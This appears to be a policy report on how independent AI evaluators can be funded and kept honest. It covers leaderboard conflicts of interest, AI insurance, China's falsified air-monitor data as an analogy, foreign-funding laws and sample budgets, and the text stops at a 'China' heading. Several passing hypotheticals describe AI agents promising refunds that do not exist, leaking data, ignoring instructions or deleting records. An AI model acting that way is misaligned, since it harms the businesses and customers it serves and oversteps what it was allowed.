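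Some of Artificial Analysis's investors have close ties to AI developers. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who funded its seed round according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), both took senior jobs at Meta in 2025. Another investor, Adam D'Angelo, has served on OpenAI's board. In September 2026, the company launched a ranking of how well models find and fix security faults, combining three tests that partners contributed or that were already open (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The partners include NVIDIA and IBM, which both publish AI models, and Vercel, whose chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, is also an investor in Artificial Analysis. Nobody has shown that these ties changed a score, but a company that helps supply a test may know its questions, so a ranking should mark which models come from its partners.

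The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena sells detailed analysis of these votes to developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, more than three times the rate the previous December. The June rate is about 12 times what METR spent in 2024.

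Arena's chief executive acknowledged that its income depends on how much customers use the service. A large developer could therefore cut its spending quickly after a bad result, without waiting for a contract to end. Some of Arena's investors also have stakes in the developers it ranks. Wiggers (2025), in *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M*, names Andreessen Horowitz as one of two lead investors and Lightspeed among the others. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, and Lightspeed in Anthropic.

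#### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers from several universities and the AI developer Cohere, accused Arena of favouring large developers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish the best score and hide the rest. According to Willison's summary, the paper also complained that Arena showed visitors models from a few companies, above all Google and OpenAI, more often than others. This gave those companies more data on what voters liked. Cohere had an interest in the matter because Arena also ranked its models.

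Arena replied that every developer could submit as many versions as it wanted, within Arena's capacity, and that large companies had submitted more. It also rejected a claim that identical models could get substantially different scores. The two copies in the disputed example scored 1,069 and 1,054, and Arena pointed out that the difference was within the margin of error.

Arena was right about the example, but a developer with many entries can exploit random error. If each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points above its true level on average. The advantage disappears if Arena ranks the released model only on votes cast after the developer has chosen it. Without that precaution, the same rules for every developer would not be enough, because a small company cannot afford 27 versions.

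Rivals have followed the same business model with mixed success. A popular free ranking does not guarantee an income, and the customers most willing to pay are the companies being ranked. Design Arena, which ranks AI-made designs, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, but most of its revenue came from businesses, chiefly AI developers buying private evaluations, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. Another rival, Yupp, attracted 1.3 million users and some paying developers but closed in March 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

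The rankings also measure what customers want to know, such as whether a model writes good code, how fast it answers and what it costs. A business choosing a model has little reason to pay for a month-long study of whether that model would help a stranger make a virus.

### Insurance for AI agents

Companies that use AI agents face more ordinary losses. An agent might promise a customer a refund the company does not offer, leak private data or delete files. In November 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard business policies. Such exclusions leave a gap that specialist insurers can fill, but they need a way to tell careful companies from careless ones.

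The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, wants to repeat what insurers did for electrical safety. It publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has agents tested against it and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, was previously METR's chief operating officer. Friedman's investment fund led the round, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became an early customer in 2026 after its agents went through thousands of simulated attacks.

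This arrangement is more promising than an ordinary certificate, as long as whoever judges the test loses money when an approved agent fails. Insurance start-ups often arrange policies for a commission while a larger insurer pays the claims, so they earn more by approving more customers, much as credit-rating agencies do. Contracts can correct this by making the start-up bear a share of the losses or return commission after a year of high claims.

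The history of cyber insurance suggests that AI insurers may be slow to demand good tests. For about two decades, most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and did little to improve their customers' security. After ransomware claims soared around 2020, many began to insist on specific protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers have only a few years of claims to learn from, and those claims become less informative with each new model.

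### Disasters larger than any policy

Insurance has a more serious limitation when the possible harm is enormous, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit and a developer's own liability stops, in practice, when it runs out of money. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cause $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that good testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent an expected $50 million of damage a year, but would reduce the expected payout on a $300 million policy by at most $150,000 a year.

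| | Everyone affected | Insurer with a $300 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $100 billion | $300 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $300,000 |
| Yearly saving from good testing | $50 million | $150,000 |

An evaluator of METR's size would be a bargain for society at $8.2 million a year. The insurer would pay less than a fiftieth of that, however accurate its information was. The insurer could also be wrong about the 1 in 1,000 by a factor of ten in either direction, because there are no past attacks of this kind to base an estimate on.

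The most practical reply from supporters of insurance draws on nuclear power, where private insurers also began with almost no claims history. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy the private cover available. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute. The limit on contributions is more than $150 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. Insurers rely on engineers' inspections where they lack claims, and each operator has a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. A similar pool of AI developers would put far more money at stake than any single policy. But Congress had to create the nuclear pool by law, and it capped the industry's liability in return.

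Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the uninsurable risk while still solvent, and compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to look for that risk in advance. The proposal would work best for kinds of failure that can cause either small or large harms. For example, an agent that ignores instructions and deletes one company's records may share a fault with an agent that could do much more damage. The proposal would work less well for biological weapons, because there may be no smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

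Insurers concerned with ordinary claims could still fund useful tools. An insurer that wants to know whether agents obey their instructions has to pay for test environments, record-keeping and trained staff, all of which evaluators also need to study more extreme risks. Someone else would have to pay to extend the work to those risks.

### Governments as customers

Governments are the only large customers with a reason to buy both product comparisons and tests for the risk of disaster. They buy AI for tax offices, hospitals and schools, so they need the same information about quality and price as a business does. They also have to deal with the consequences of a disaster, including for people who never used the product.

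Purchasing rules can quickly create a market for testing. Since 2011 the US government's FedRAMP programme has required security assessments of cloud services that federal agencies use, and accredited firms have built businesses on doing them. However, the cloud company normally hires the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. A government could avoid this by buying AI tests directly. If 80 public bodies each paid $100,000 a year for a subscription covering every model they might use, they would raise $8 million, about as much as METR spent in 2024. Because taxpayers would already have paid for the tests, the evaluator could publish its findings without a paywall.

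Hospital purchasing officials would still ask mainly about hospitals. The subscription contract would therefore have to reserve perhaps a third of the money for studying severe risks that no individual department would choose to study. It should also run for several years, so that officials can't quickly end the funding if a report embarrasses them over a model they chose.

Small countries could buy testing jointly, as ICRT's members do. If five large, fifteen medium-sized and ten small countries paid ICRT's 2021 European fees, they would raise about €1.3 million a year, roughly a sixth of METR's spending. To cover all of METR's spending, each small country would have to pay about €36,000 and each large one about €860,000. Few consumer groups could spend the larger sum on a single subject, but it would be a minor item in the budget of a rich country's digital ministry.

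## One-party states and limits on foreign money

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on someone who can defy a government, such as a judge who enforces a levy or a newspaper that prints a suppressed finding. In a one-party state, the ruling party controls the courts, the press and the budget, and private groups need its permission to operate. An evaluator there cannot escape political pressure by changing its source of income. Many other governments, including some elected ones, limit the foreign donations that could make up for weak philanthropy at home.

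China matters most here because it has several frontier developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its government has also long measured air pollution, a politically awkward subject, and researchers have checked how honestly it has done so.

### The day the monitors became automatic

Until 2013, local environmental bureaus ran China's air monitoring stations and sent the readings to the central government, which did not validate them. From 2005, city leaders' careers depended partly on environmental targets, so Beijing was judging officials on readings they controlled. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported suspicious levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day".

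In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine-particle pollution, which were typically worse than the official figures. As public distrust grew, the central government built a network that sends readings straight to Beijing and to public websites. Cities joined in three waves between January 2013 and November 2014.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities, allowing for season and weather. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so the readings should not have jumped if they had been reported honestly before. They rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. Satellites and the monitors at US consulates showed no jump in pollution at the same time. Reported levels remained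 higher over the following year.

The cheating varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with good enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. Officials concentrated on PM10, which affected their careers because it determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. Automation raised reported nitrogen dioxide by only 6 per cent and had no clear effect on reported sulphur dioxide. If a ministry judged AI developers by a single safety score, that score would need the most careful checking.

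### Cotton gauze, water cannon and side contracts

Automation made recorded readings harder to change, but officials could still tamper with the air that reached the instruments. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton gauze into the samplers. In the months around December 2017, officials in seven cities had water sprayed at nine stations. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that some of them lost their posts.

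The best-documented case is Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. After the ministry criticised its pollution in 2017, the former head of the environmental bureau told an official to "beautify" the data. His helpers, who received about $460 a month plus masks and hats to hide their identities, interfered with six stations more than 100 times in a year, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018). A court sent the former bureau head and four others to prison for six months to two years.

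By then the environment ministry had taken control of 1,436 of the stations from the cities and barred local authorities from the equipment, The Daily Star reported. From 2016 six private firms ran the stations under contracts with the ministry, which paid all the operating costs. Where the ministry split a province's stations between two contracts, no firm could hold both. As in Gujarat's experiment with pollution audits, the party being monitored neither chose nor paid its monitor.

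The cities found another way to reward the monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus gave to the six firms for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. After the reform, the quarterly chance that a city gave such a contract to the firm running its national stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

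Once a city had signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, while satellites detected no change. Local officials also took fewer enforcement actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. The rise in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Nobody has produced a written deal, and a city might have had other reasons to hire a firm it already knew. But an ordinary business relationship would not explain why the stations reported a fall in pollution that satellites did not detect.

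The ministry could have barred the firms from doing other work for the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it chose not to because the firms might then have declined to bid. A ban on side contracts in AI evaluation would carry the same risk.

China has since tightened the rules with a national regulation that took effect in January 2026. It covers both public monitoring and companies' self-monitoring, and introduces new penalties, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*. The government also plans to cut manual work in the network by 70 per cent by 2030 (Henan Provincial Government's *PM2.5 falls as China advances green goals* (2026)). Fewer people will handle the instruments, but the firms that maintain them will still want local contracts.

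### When a central government wants the truth

Beijing had good reasons to want honest air data. It needed to know which local officials were missing their targets, and it could blame them for bad results. Foreign diplomats and satellites could also expose false figures, so lying had become less useful.

Where these conditions are missing, the same government has withheld figures that reflected on national policy and that satellites could not measure. In 2013, the year it began automating air monitors, the environment ministry refused to release a national soil pollution survey, calling it a state secret. It published a summary in 2014, which showed about 16 per cent of samples over the limit. In August 2023, the statistics bureau suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate after it had reached a record 21.3 per cent. It resumed publication the following January with a new method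 that excluded students.

AI falls between these cases. Chinese leaders probably want accurate private reports on whether a domestic model could help criminals attack a power grid, because such an attack would hurt China too. They have much less reason to publish findings that a leading Chinese model is dangerous or behind its American rivals. A state evaluator could therefore report truthfully to its own government but share only selected findings with everyone else.

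The state's definition of safety also affects how evaluators spend their time. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists content that violates "core socialist values" as the first category of risk. An evaluator could do this testing rigorously and still learn little about cyberattacks or loss of control.

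### Who tests frontier models in China

Three organisations illustrate the main kinds of Chinese evaluator. All have links to the state, but they differ in their income and in what they publish.

| Organisation | Main sources of money | What it publishes about named companies |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | The state, plus fees for testing and certification | Lists of products that have passed its assessments |
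| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly government funding | Risk results for named Chinese and foreign models |
| Concordia AI | Income as a social enterprise, including advisory work | Comparisons of models from named developers |

CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and has the closest relationship with the companies it tests. Developers pay for an assessment and can advertise a pass, as with other company-paid certificates. A list of passes omits the products that failed or were never submitted.

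Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more, but it also builds its own models, so it competes with the companies it assesses. In 2025 it tested recent models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. It set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should suspend work, and found that no model had crossed a red line. Other researchers can test that finding on models with public weights, but a competitor is poorly placed to decide where the lines should be.

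GovAI's profile *Brian Tse* describes Concordia AI, which Tse founded, as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Repeating the same tests every few months fills a gap left by one-off studies.

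Concordia is the closest of the three to a private evaluator such as METR, but outsiders know less about its finances. American non-profits must publish tax filings, while a private Chinese company can keep most of its accounts confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Concordia earns from advising developers whose models it compares.

The three are also too closely connected to serve as full checks on one another. Concordia wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tse sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps lead. These ties may well give Concordia influence that an outsider would lack, but they also give it more to lose from a report that embarrasses a partner.

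Foreign evaluators have had limited cooperation from Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer a 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). The two Chinese companies' silence is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers cooperate less than others.

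### What the laws on foreign money allow

Whether a foreign foundation can fund a new evaluator in a country without donors of its own depends on local law. The rules are often stricter for gifts than for sales.

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect in 2017 and put the police in charge of registering them. A foreign foundation can either open a representative office, which needs a state body as sponsor, or file a temporary project of up to a year with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, a public institution, an official mass organisation or a registered social organisation. A public university would qualify, but a social enterprise set up as a company would not. Chinese groups may not take money from a foreign foundation that has done neither.

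India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires non-profits to register with the home ministry before they accept foreign donations. Applicants normally need a three-year record of activity, although a newer group can ask permission to accept a particular gift. Since 2020, all foreign donations have had to arrive through one branch of the State Bank of India, and recipients cannot pass them on to other organisations. A foreign donor therefore cannot fund a central Indian body that makes grants to several small evaluators. The law also caps administrative costs at 20 per cent of foreign income, with an exemption for some research staff.

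An evaluator that passes these tests can still lose its registration. The Centre for Policy Research, a respected think tank in Delhi, had received most of its money from abroad. The home ministry cancelled its registration in January 2024, arguing among other things that it had used foreign funds to publish material on current affairs. The centre denied wrongdoing. An AI evaluator that published a timely warning about a popular chatbot could face a similar argument.

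India's law limiting foreign funding exempts payment for services in the ordinary course of business. An American developer could therefore pay an Indian company to test its model more easily than an American foundation could pay an Indian non-profit to do the same work. Though meant to limit foreign influence, the law pushes evaluators towards income from the companies they assess.

"Foreign-agent" laws generally make groups with foreign support register and label themselves, and some also impose taxes or require permission for each grant.

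| Law | What a non-profit evaluator could receive from a foreign foundation |
|---|---|
| China, 2017 | Grants through a registered office or a temporary project with an eligible partner |
| India, 2010, amended in 2020 | Grants after registration or specific permission |
| Russia, 2012, widened in 2022 | Grants from groups that the state has not banned, at the price of a "foreign agent" label on its publications |
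| Georgia, 2025 | Only grants that the government has approved |
| El Salvador, 2025 | Up to 70 per cent of each grant after a 30 per cent tax, unless the government gives an exemption |

Supporters of these laws argue that citizens deserve to know when foreigners pay for political advocacy. Disclosure alone would do little harm to an honest evaluator, since METR and Epoch AI already name their donors. The laws become dangerous when they let officials choose who may receive money, or impose labels that make companies and public bodies afraid to cooperate.

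### Crash tests with imported money

Foreign donors can sometimes achieve a lot without funding a local organisation. Global NCAP, a British charity, promotes independent crash tests in countries where regulators and consumer groups do few of their own. Its main donors are Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation, a charity that grew out of the international motor-sport federation.

In 2013 Global NCAP crash-tested five popular Indian models at a laboratory in Germany. Because the tests were done abroad, most of the money did not have to go to an Indian non-profit. All five cars scored zero stars for adult protection. A Nissan executive called the tests "absurd" and India's carmakers' association accused the charity of "scaremongering", according to Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE*. But Toyota made airbags standard within a year, and reported eight months later that its sales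 had risen by 19 per cent. India introduced front and side crash standards for new models in 2017, and a car made by the Indian company Tata earned the first five-star result the following year.

The government had promised its own rating programme, Bharat NCAP, in November 2014 but did not issue its first ratings until December 2023, so donors had to keep the foreign tests going for the nine years in between. FIA Foundation's *Official Bharat NCAP launched to enhance vehicle safety in India* calls the new programme a direct result of the campaign. The foundation paid for that campaign and has an interest in claiming credit, but the sequence of events supports the claim. Other pressures, including the death of a government minister in a car crash in 2014, probably helped.

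The domestic programme is easier on manufacturers. They normally volunteer their cars and pay for the tests, and nearly all the early ratings were four or five stars. In 2024, by contrast, Global NCAP gave zero stars to an electric Citroën made in India. A government that takes over from a foreign evaluator should keep the power to buy and test products that their makers have not volunteered, since much of the foreign evaluator's effect came from weak results.

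Latin NCAP, which Global NCAP supports, has tested cars for all of Latin America since 2010, and no single government has an obvious duty to take it over. It published 12 new results in 2024, ranging from zero to five stars. It can also retest a car whose maker paid for the original test, and did so twice that year. Global NCAP still spent €1.9 million supporting it. Chile's plan to require safety labels where cars are sold has been delayed.

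The nature of outside money has changed. In 2016 Global NCAP's president, David Ward, answered accusations of commercial motives by naming Bloomberg and the FIA Foundation as the organization's two main sources of revenue. Global NCAP's *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024) shows a different pattern of funding.

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
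| "Vehicle sponsorship" | €1.11 million (28%) | €4.39 million (64%) |
| Bloomberg | €1.86 million (47%) | €1.52 million (22%) |
| FIA Foundation | €0.91 million (23%) | €0.90 million (13%) |
| Other grants | €0.05 million (1%) | €0.05 million (1%) |

Vehicle sponsorship appears to mean tests that manufacturers pay for. The practice began years earlier, when manufacturers volunteered and paid for 19 of the first 50 cars tested in India (Autocar Professional's *Global NCAP likely to conduct crash tests in India*). In 2024 the charity listed €2.94 million of spending on sponsored cars, about €1.4 million less than it received in sponsorship. If the two figures cover the same tests, carmakers' fees now help fund the rest of its work, and a manufacturer that stopped volunteering would leave a gap in the budget. The poor ratings of 2024 suggest that this has not yet made its ratings more lenient.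 Global NCAP (2026) announced that Bloomberg has also renewed its support as part of a five-year, $350 million road safety programme.

A foreign charity could test AI in much the same way, by querying a country's public chatbots from abroad in local languages and publishing the results where local journalists would see them. Global NCAP, which worked on three continents, spent €6.5 million in 2024, less than METR spent that year. AI testing is easier to block, though, because an AI company can close a tester's account, while a carmaker cannot stop anyone from buying its cars.

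### Can foreigners trust a state-controlled evaluator?

Sceptics argue that a good method is not enough when the state can decide which results appear. In a democracy, a minister who suppresses a finding has to worry about leaks, opposition politicians and rival evaluators. A Chinese institute has fewer of these protections, and its staff take much greater risks if they publish against orders. Foreign readers might see many accurate reports without knowing that an important one was withheld.

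The opposing view is that state control does not make a result false, and that every government's institute has interests to protect. The American institute that found DeepSeek's models inferior also works to promote American AI. China's central government greatly improved its air data without giving up control of them. Domestic researchers have also been able to expose cheating. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* has three authors, two of whom work at a university in Shanghai.

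The second view is right about many individual results, but it accounts less well for what goes unpublished. The Shanghai researchers used a public database of government contracts to expose local governments, which Beijing also wants to control. In 2024 the authorities restricted that database to the most recent three years, so a similar study of older contracts would now be much harder to start.

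Foreign governments could reasonably use a Chinese evaluator's findings if they had ways to check them. The least expensive way is for the evaluator to publish its software, settings and a sample of its questions, so that anyone can repeat the tests on a model with public weights. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever possible, including those of private auditors. An evaluator should also disclose its contracts with the companies it tests, because side contracts undermined China's air monitors.

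Joint testing can cover models that outsiders cannot download. If a state institute runs 100 tests and falsifies ten results, a foreign partner that repeats 20 tests at random has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests. The partner must choose the 20 after the institute has committed to its results. The two should also agree in advance to publish any disagreement, or either government could suppress it.

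**A complete register of planned tests**, like those for drug trials, would reveal selective publication if the institute later marked each test as published, withheld for security or abandoned. A foreign partner could inspect a random sample of the withheld results under a confidentiality agreement. American institutes would have to accept the same inspection, which is probably the hardest condition for either side to meet.

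Independent measurements need stable funding too. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared official readings in five cities with those from US diplomatic buildings between 2015 and 2017. In March 2025 the State Department stopped publishing air readings from its embassies worldwide, citing a lack of money.

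## Worked budgets for four kinds of country

Before a government chooses how to fund an evaluator, it needs to know what the evaluator would cost, how much each source could raise, and how much money would be left after a political dispute or an economic slump. The budgets and proposals below are this report's own, and they assume that a euro buys $1.15, £0.87 or ₹100.

### An evaluator for €20 million a year

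The reference evaluator employs 50 people and tests ten frontier models a year. Unlike METR, it pays for all its tokens.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 35 technical staff at €170,000 and 15 others at €90,000, with pensions and payroll taxes | €7.3 million |
| Tokens | Ten models and one incident investigation | €4.8 million |
| Secure computing | 64 rented chips at $2.50 an hour each, plus €0.8 million for security | €2.0 million |
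| Human comparison tests | Three people attempt each of 150 long tasks | €1.5 million |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats 20% of the tests | €1.0 million |
| Insurance and lawyers | Allowance | €1.0 million |
| Offices, travel and publishing | Allowance | €1.4 million |
| Reserve | 5% of the budget | €1.0 million |
| **Total** | | **€20.0 million** |

This is almost three times what METR spent in 2024 and about a quarter of the British institute's budget in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI would cover it for one year.

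The budget bases pay on *Misuse Red Team*, a 2026 AI Security Institute job advertisement with salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for most recruits. Someone in the middle of that range earns about £110,000, and the employer's pension contribution of about £18,000 and payroll taxes bring the total to about €165,000. A research post at METR pays $250,000 to $450,000, and matching the midpoint would add €4.7 million to the budget. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a defence research job in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,241. Pay at that level would save €3.5 million if good candidates accepted it. So the budget could range from about €16.5 million to €25 million depending on pay alone.

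The token estimate depends on how long the tasks are. A task that takes a person an hour costs an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work costs billions, according to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*. Most of those tokens are cheap, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and developers charge less for text they have already stored. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the cost of a run in dollars is

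**0.20 × R + 8 × I + 40 × O**

- **R** is the number of stored tokens the model rereads, in millions.
- **I** is new input, in millions.
- **O** is output, in millions.

A run of 50 million tokens costs $45.50 if 95 per cent of the tokens are stored text being reread, 4 per cent are new input and 1 per cent are output. Without the discount for stored text, it would cost about $416. The $45.50 estimate is plausible, since the AI Security Institute paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens.

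For each model, the budget covers:

- 289 tasks at 50 million tokens, with eight attempts at each ($105,000)
- 50 week-long tasks at a billion tokens, with eight attempts at each ($364,000)
- four open-ended research runs at $10,000 each ($40,000).

The repeated attempts are expensive but necessary. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a customer-service test on which performance can fall from 60 per cent in a single run to 25 per cent if an agent has to succeed eight times. The article also calculates that running one large set of agent tests would cost $40,000 once and $320,000 eight times.

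The $10,000 limit for a research run comes from an experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. For each model, METR (2026) estimated the budget above which people would become more cost-effective than the agent. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. To make this comparison, an evaluator also needs to know what the work costs when people do it.

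The reference budget therefore pays people $150 an hour to attempt 50 week-long tasks and 100 day-long ones, and adds a third for recruitment and failed attempts. The total is much more than METR needed for its earlier work on shorter tasks. A co-author of the METR paper put the cost of timing people at more than $150,000 in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

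Token costs are the hardest item to forecast. Ben Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, which fits the figure here. Cottier also found that the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, but evaluators have to test the newest models on harder tasks, which use more tokens. Hugging Face reports that choosing only tasks of medium difficulty makes agent tests two to three and a half times cheaper without much change in how models rank. That works for comparing models, but a test for dangerous abilities has to include the hardest tasks.

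### What €20 million requires from a single source

| Source | What would raise €20 million | Size of a real scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | €500 million at a 4% payout | Stiftung Warentest has basic capital of €180 million |
| Levy | 0.01% of €200 billion | The EU charged large platforms €58.2 million for 2025 |
| Subscriptions | 400,000 subscribers at €50 each after costs | Stiftung Warentest had 577,000 subscribers on average in 2023 |

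An endowment of €500 million would be large for a tester but only a sixth the size of Germany's environmental foundation. The 4 per cent payout is optimistic, because Stiftung Warentest earned 3.3 per cent on its €210 million of investments in 2023, before it set money aside for inflation. At that return, an evaluator would need about €610 million to produce the same income, even if its costs never rose. The country budgets below assume a payout of 3 per cent.

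A levy of 0.01 per cent would raise €20 million from €200 billion of AI spending, but few countries have that much spending to charge. It is almost a tenth of the $2.59 trillion that Gartner (2026) forecast for worldwide AI spending in 2026. More than half of the world total is infrastructure such as servers and chips. AI models account for only $32.6 billion, according to Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026*.

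Germany shows how much it matters what a levy is charged on. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, expects Germany's IT and telecommunications market to reach €246.4 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.01 per cent on that would raise €24.6 million, but much of it would come from phone and laptop sales. Bitkom puts revenue from AI platforms at only €3.1 billion, on which the same rate would raise €310,000. To raise €20 million from AI platforms, Germany would have to charge 0.65 per cent.

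The smaller base is also uncertain. Bitkom had earlier forecast €4.1 billion for 2026. It then cut the forecast by a quarter, even though it raised expected growth from 61 to 76 per cent. It must therefore have lowered its estimate of the previous year's revenue, from about €2.5 billion to €1.8 billion. A government that had set its rate using the first forecast would have raised €15 million instead of €20 million. It should base the rate on companies' sales returns rather than market estimates.

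The subscription target is probably the hardest to meet, although it looks the most familiar. Stiftung Warentest had 109,000 website customers at the end of 2023 and received about €49 from each that year, before costs. An AI evaluator would need nearly four times as many customers, and each would have to pay more.

### Four mixes

No single funding source is both large enough and safe enough, so each mix combines several. The small-country column is for one evaluator shared by ten countries of about 5 million people each.

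| Yearly income, € million | Germany | India | China | Ten small countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment, at 3% | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Levy | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Government money | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Contracts and subscriptions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Separate foreign partner | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

The evaluators also need different rules, because a board that would be independent in Germany could not be in China. In all four cases, developers may comment on test plans but may not appoint anyone.

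| | Who appoints the board | Who picks the models | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Parliament by a two-thirds majority, science academies and consumer groups, three members each | The chief scientist, using published criteria | The evaluator |
| India | The chief justice, the leader of the opposition and the head of the national science academy | The chief scientist, using published criteria | The evaluator |
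| China | Several central government bodies | A published rule; the foreign partner draws the tests to repeat | The state for the main report; the partner for its own tests |
| Ten small countries | Each government appoints one member, and their science academies jointly appoint ten | The director, using published criteria | The evaluator, with no national veto |

#### Germany, and how Japan would differ

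Germany would need to provide €200 million in capital, slightly more than it built up for the product tester Stiftung Warentest. It could again place the money in a private-law foundation. The government would pay its €4 million through a five-year contract to test models that ministries want to use.

The levy would take 0.32 per cent of AI-platform revenue. It would need an act of parliament and careful drafting, because German constitutional law allows special levies only under strict conditions. The payers must form a distinct group with a particular responsibility for the task, and the spending must benefit them. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted such a levy on banks and other financial companies to fund their regulator, BaFin. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell frontier models if the law made testing part of their supervision. A levy on the whole technology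 market would be harder to defend, because it would include businesses, such as phone shops, that have no particular responsibility for what chatbots can do.

Japan could use much the same mix. Since 1993 it has charged broadcasters and mobile phone companies a yearly fee for using the radio spectrum, which it spends on monitoring and improving spectrum use. An AI levy would need a similar statute. An endowment invested mainly in Japanese bonds would need €300 million to produce €6 million a year if it could pay out only 2 per cent. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers that refuse to cooperate, so parliament would also have to add a duty to give evaluators access.

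#### India

Indian salaries could make the evaluator cheaper. If it paid technical staff as much as the Alan Turing Institute does, and other staff €25,000 a year, the total would fall to about €15.5 million. But tokens would cost the same in India as in Europe, and the best researchers could still leave for higher pay abroad, so the funding target remains €20 million.

About 300 large banks, insurers and telephone companies that use AI would pay the levy, at about €20,000 each. A charge on foreign developers would be fairer but riskier. India abolished a 2 per cent tax on foreign online sellers in 2024. It abolished a 6 per cent tax on online advertising in 2025, while it was negotiating a trade deal with the United States.

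Parliament should create the evaluator as a statutory body and let it keep the charge in its own fund, as India's stock market regulator does with its fees. If the money went into the government's general account, parliament would have to vote on it every year. The law could also provide €100 million of capital (about a tenth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget) and a grant of €8 million a year for five years.

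The remaining €3 million would come from selling tests in Indian languages to foreign governments and consumer groups. India's limits on foreign donations would not apply to these sales, because they exempt payments for services. The evaluator should charge realistic prices, or the home ministry could call the contracts disguised donations. The evaluator should not sell tests to the developers it assesses.

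Parliament could later weaken the appointments committee. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court put the chief justice on the committee that chooses election commissioners until parliament passed a law on how to appoint them. The law parliament passed that December gave the chief justice's seat to a government minister. Long, staggered terms would at least protect board members already in office.

#### China

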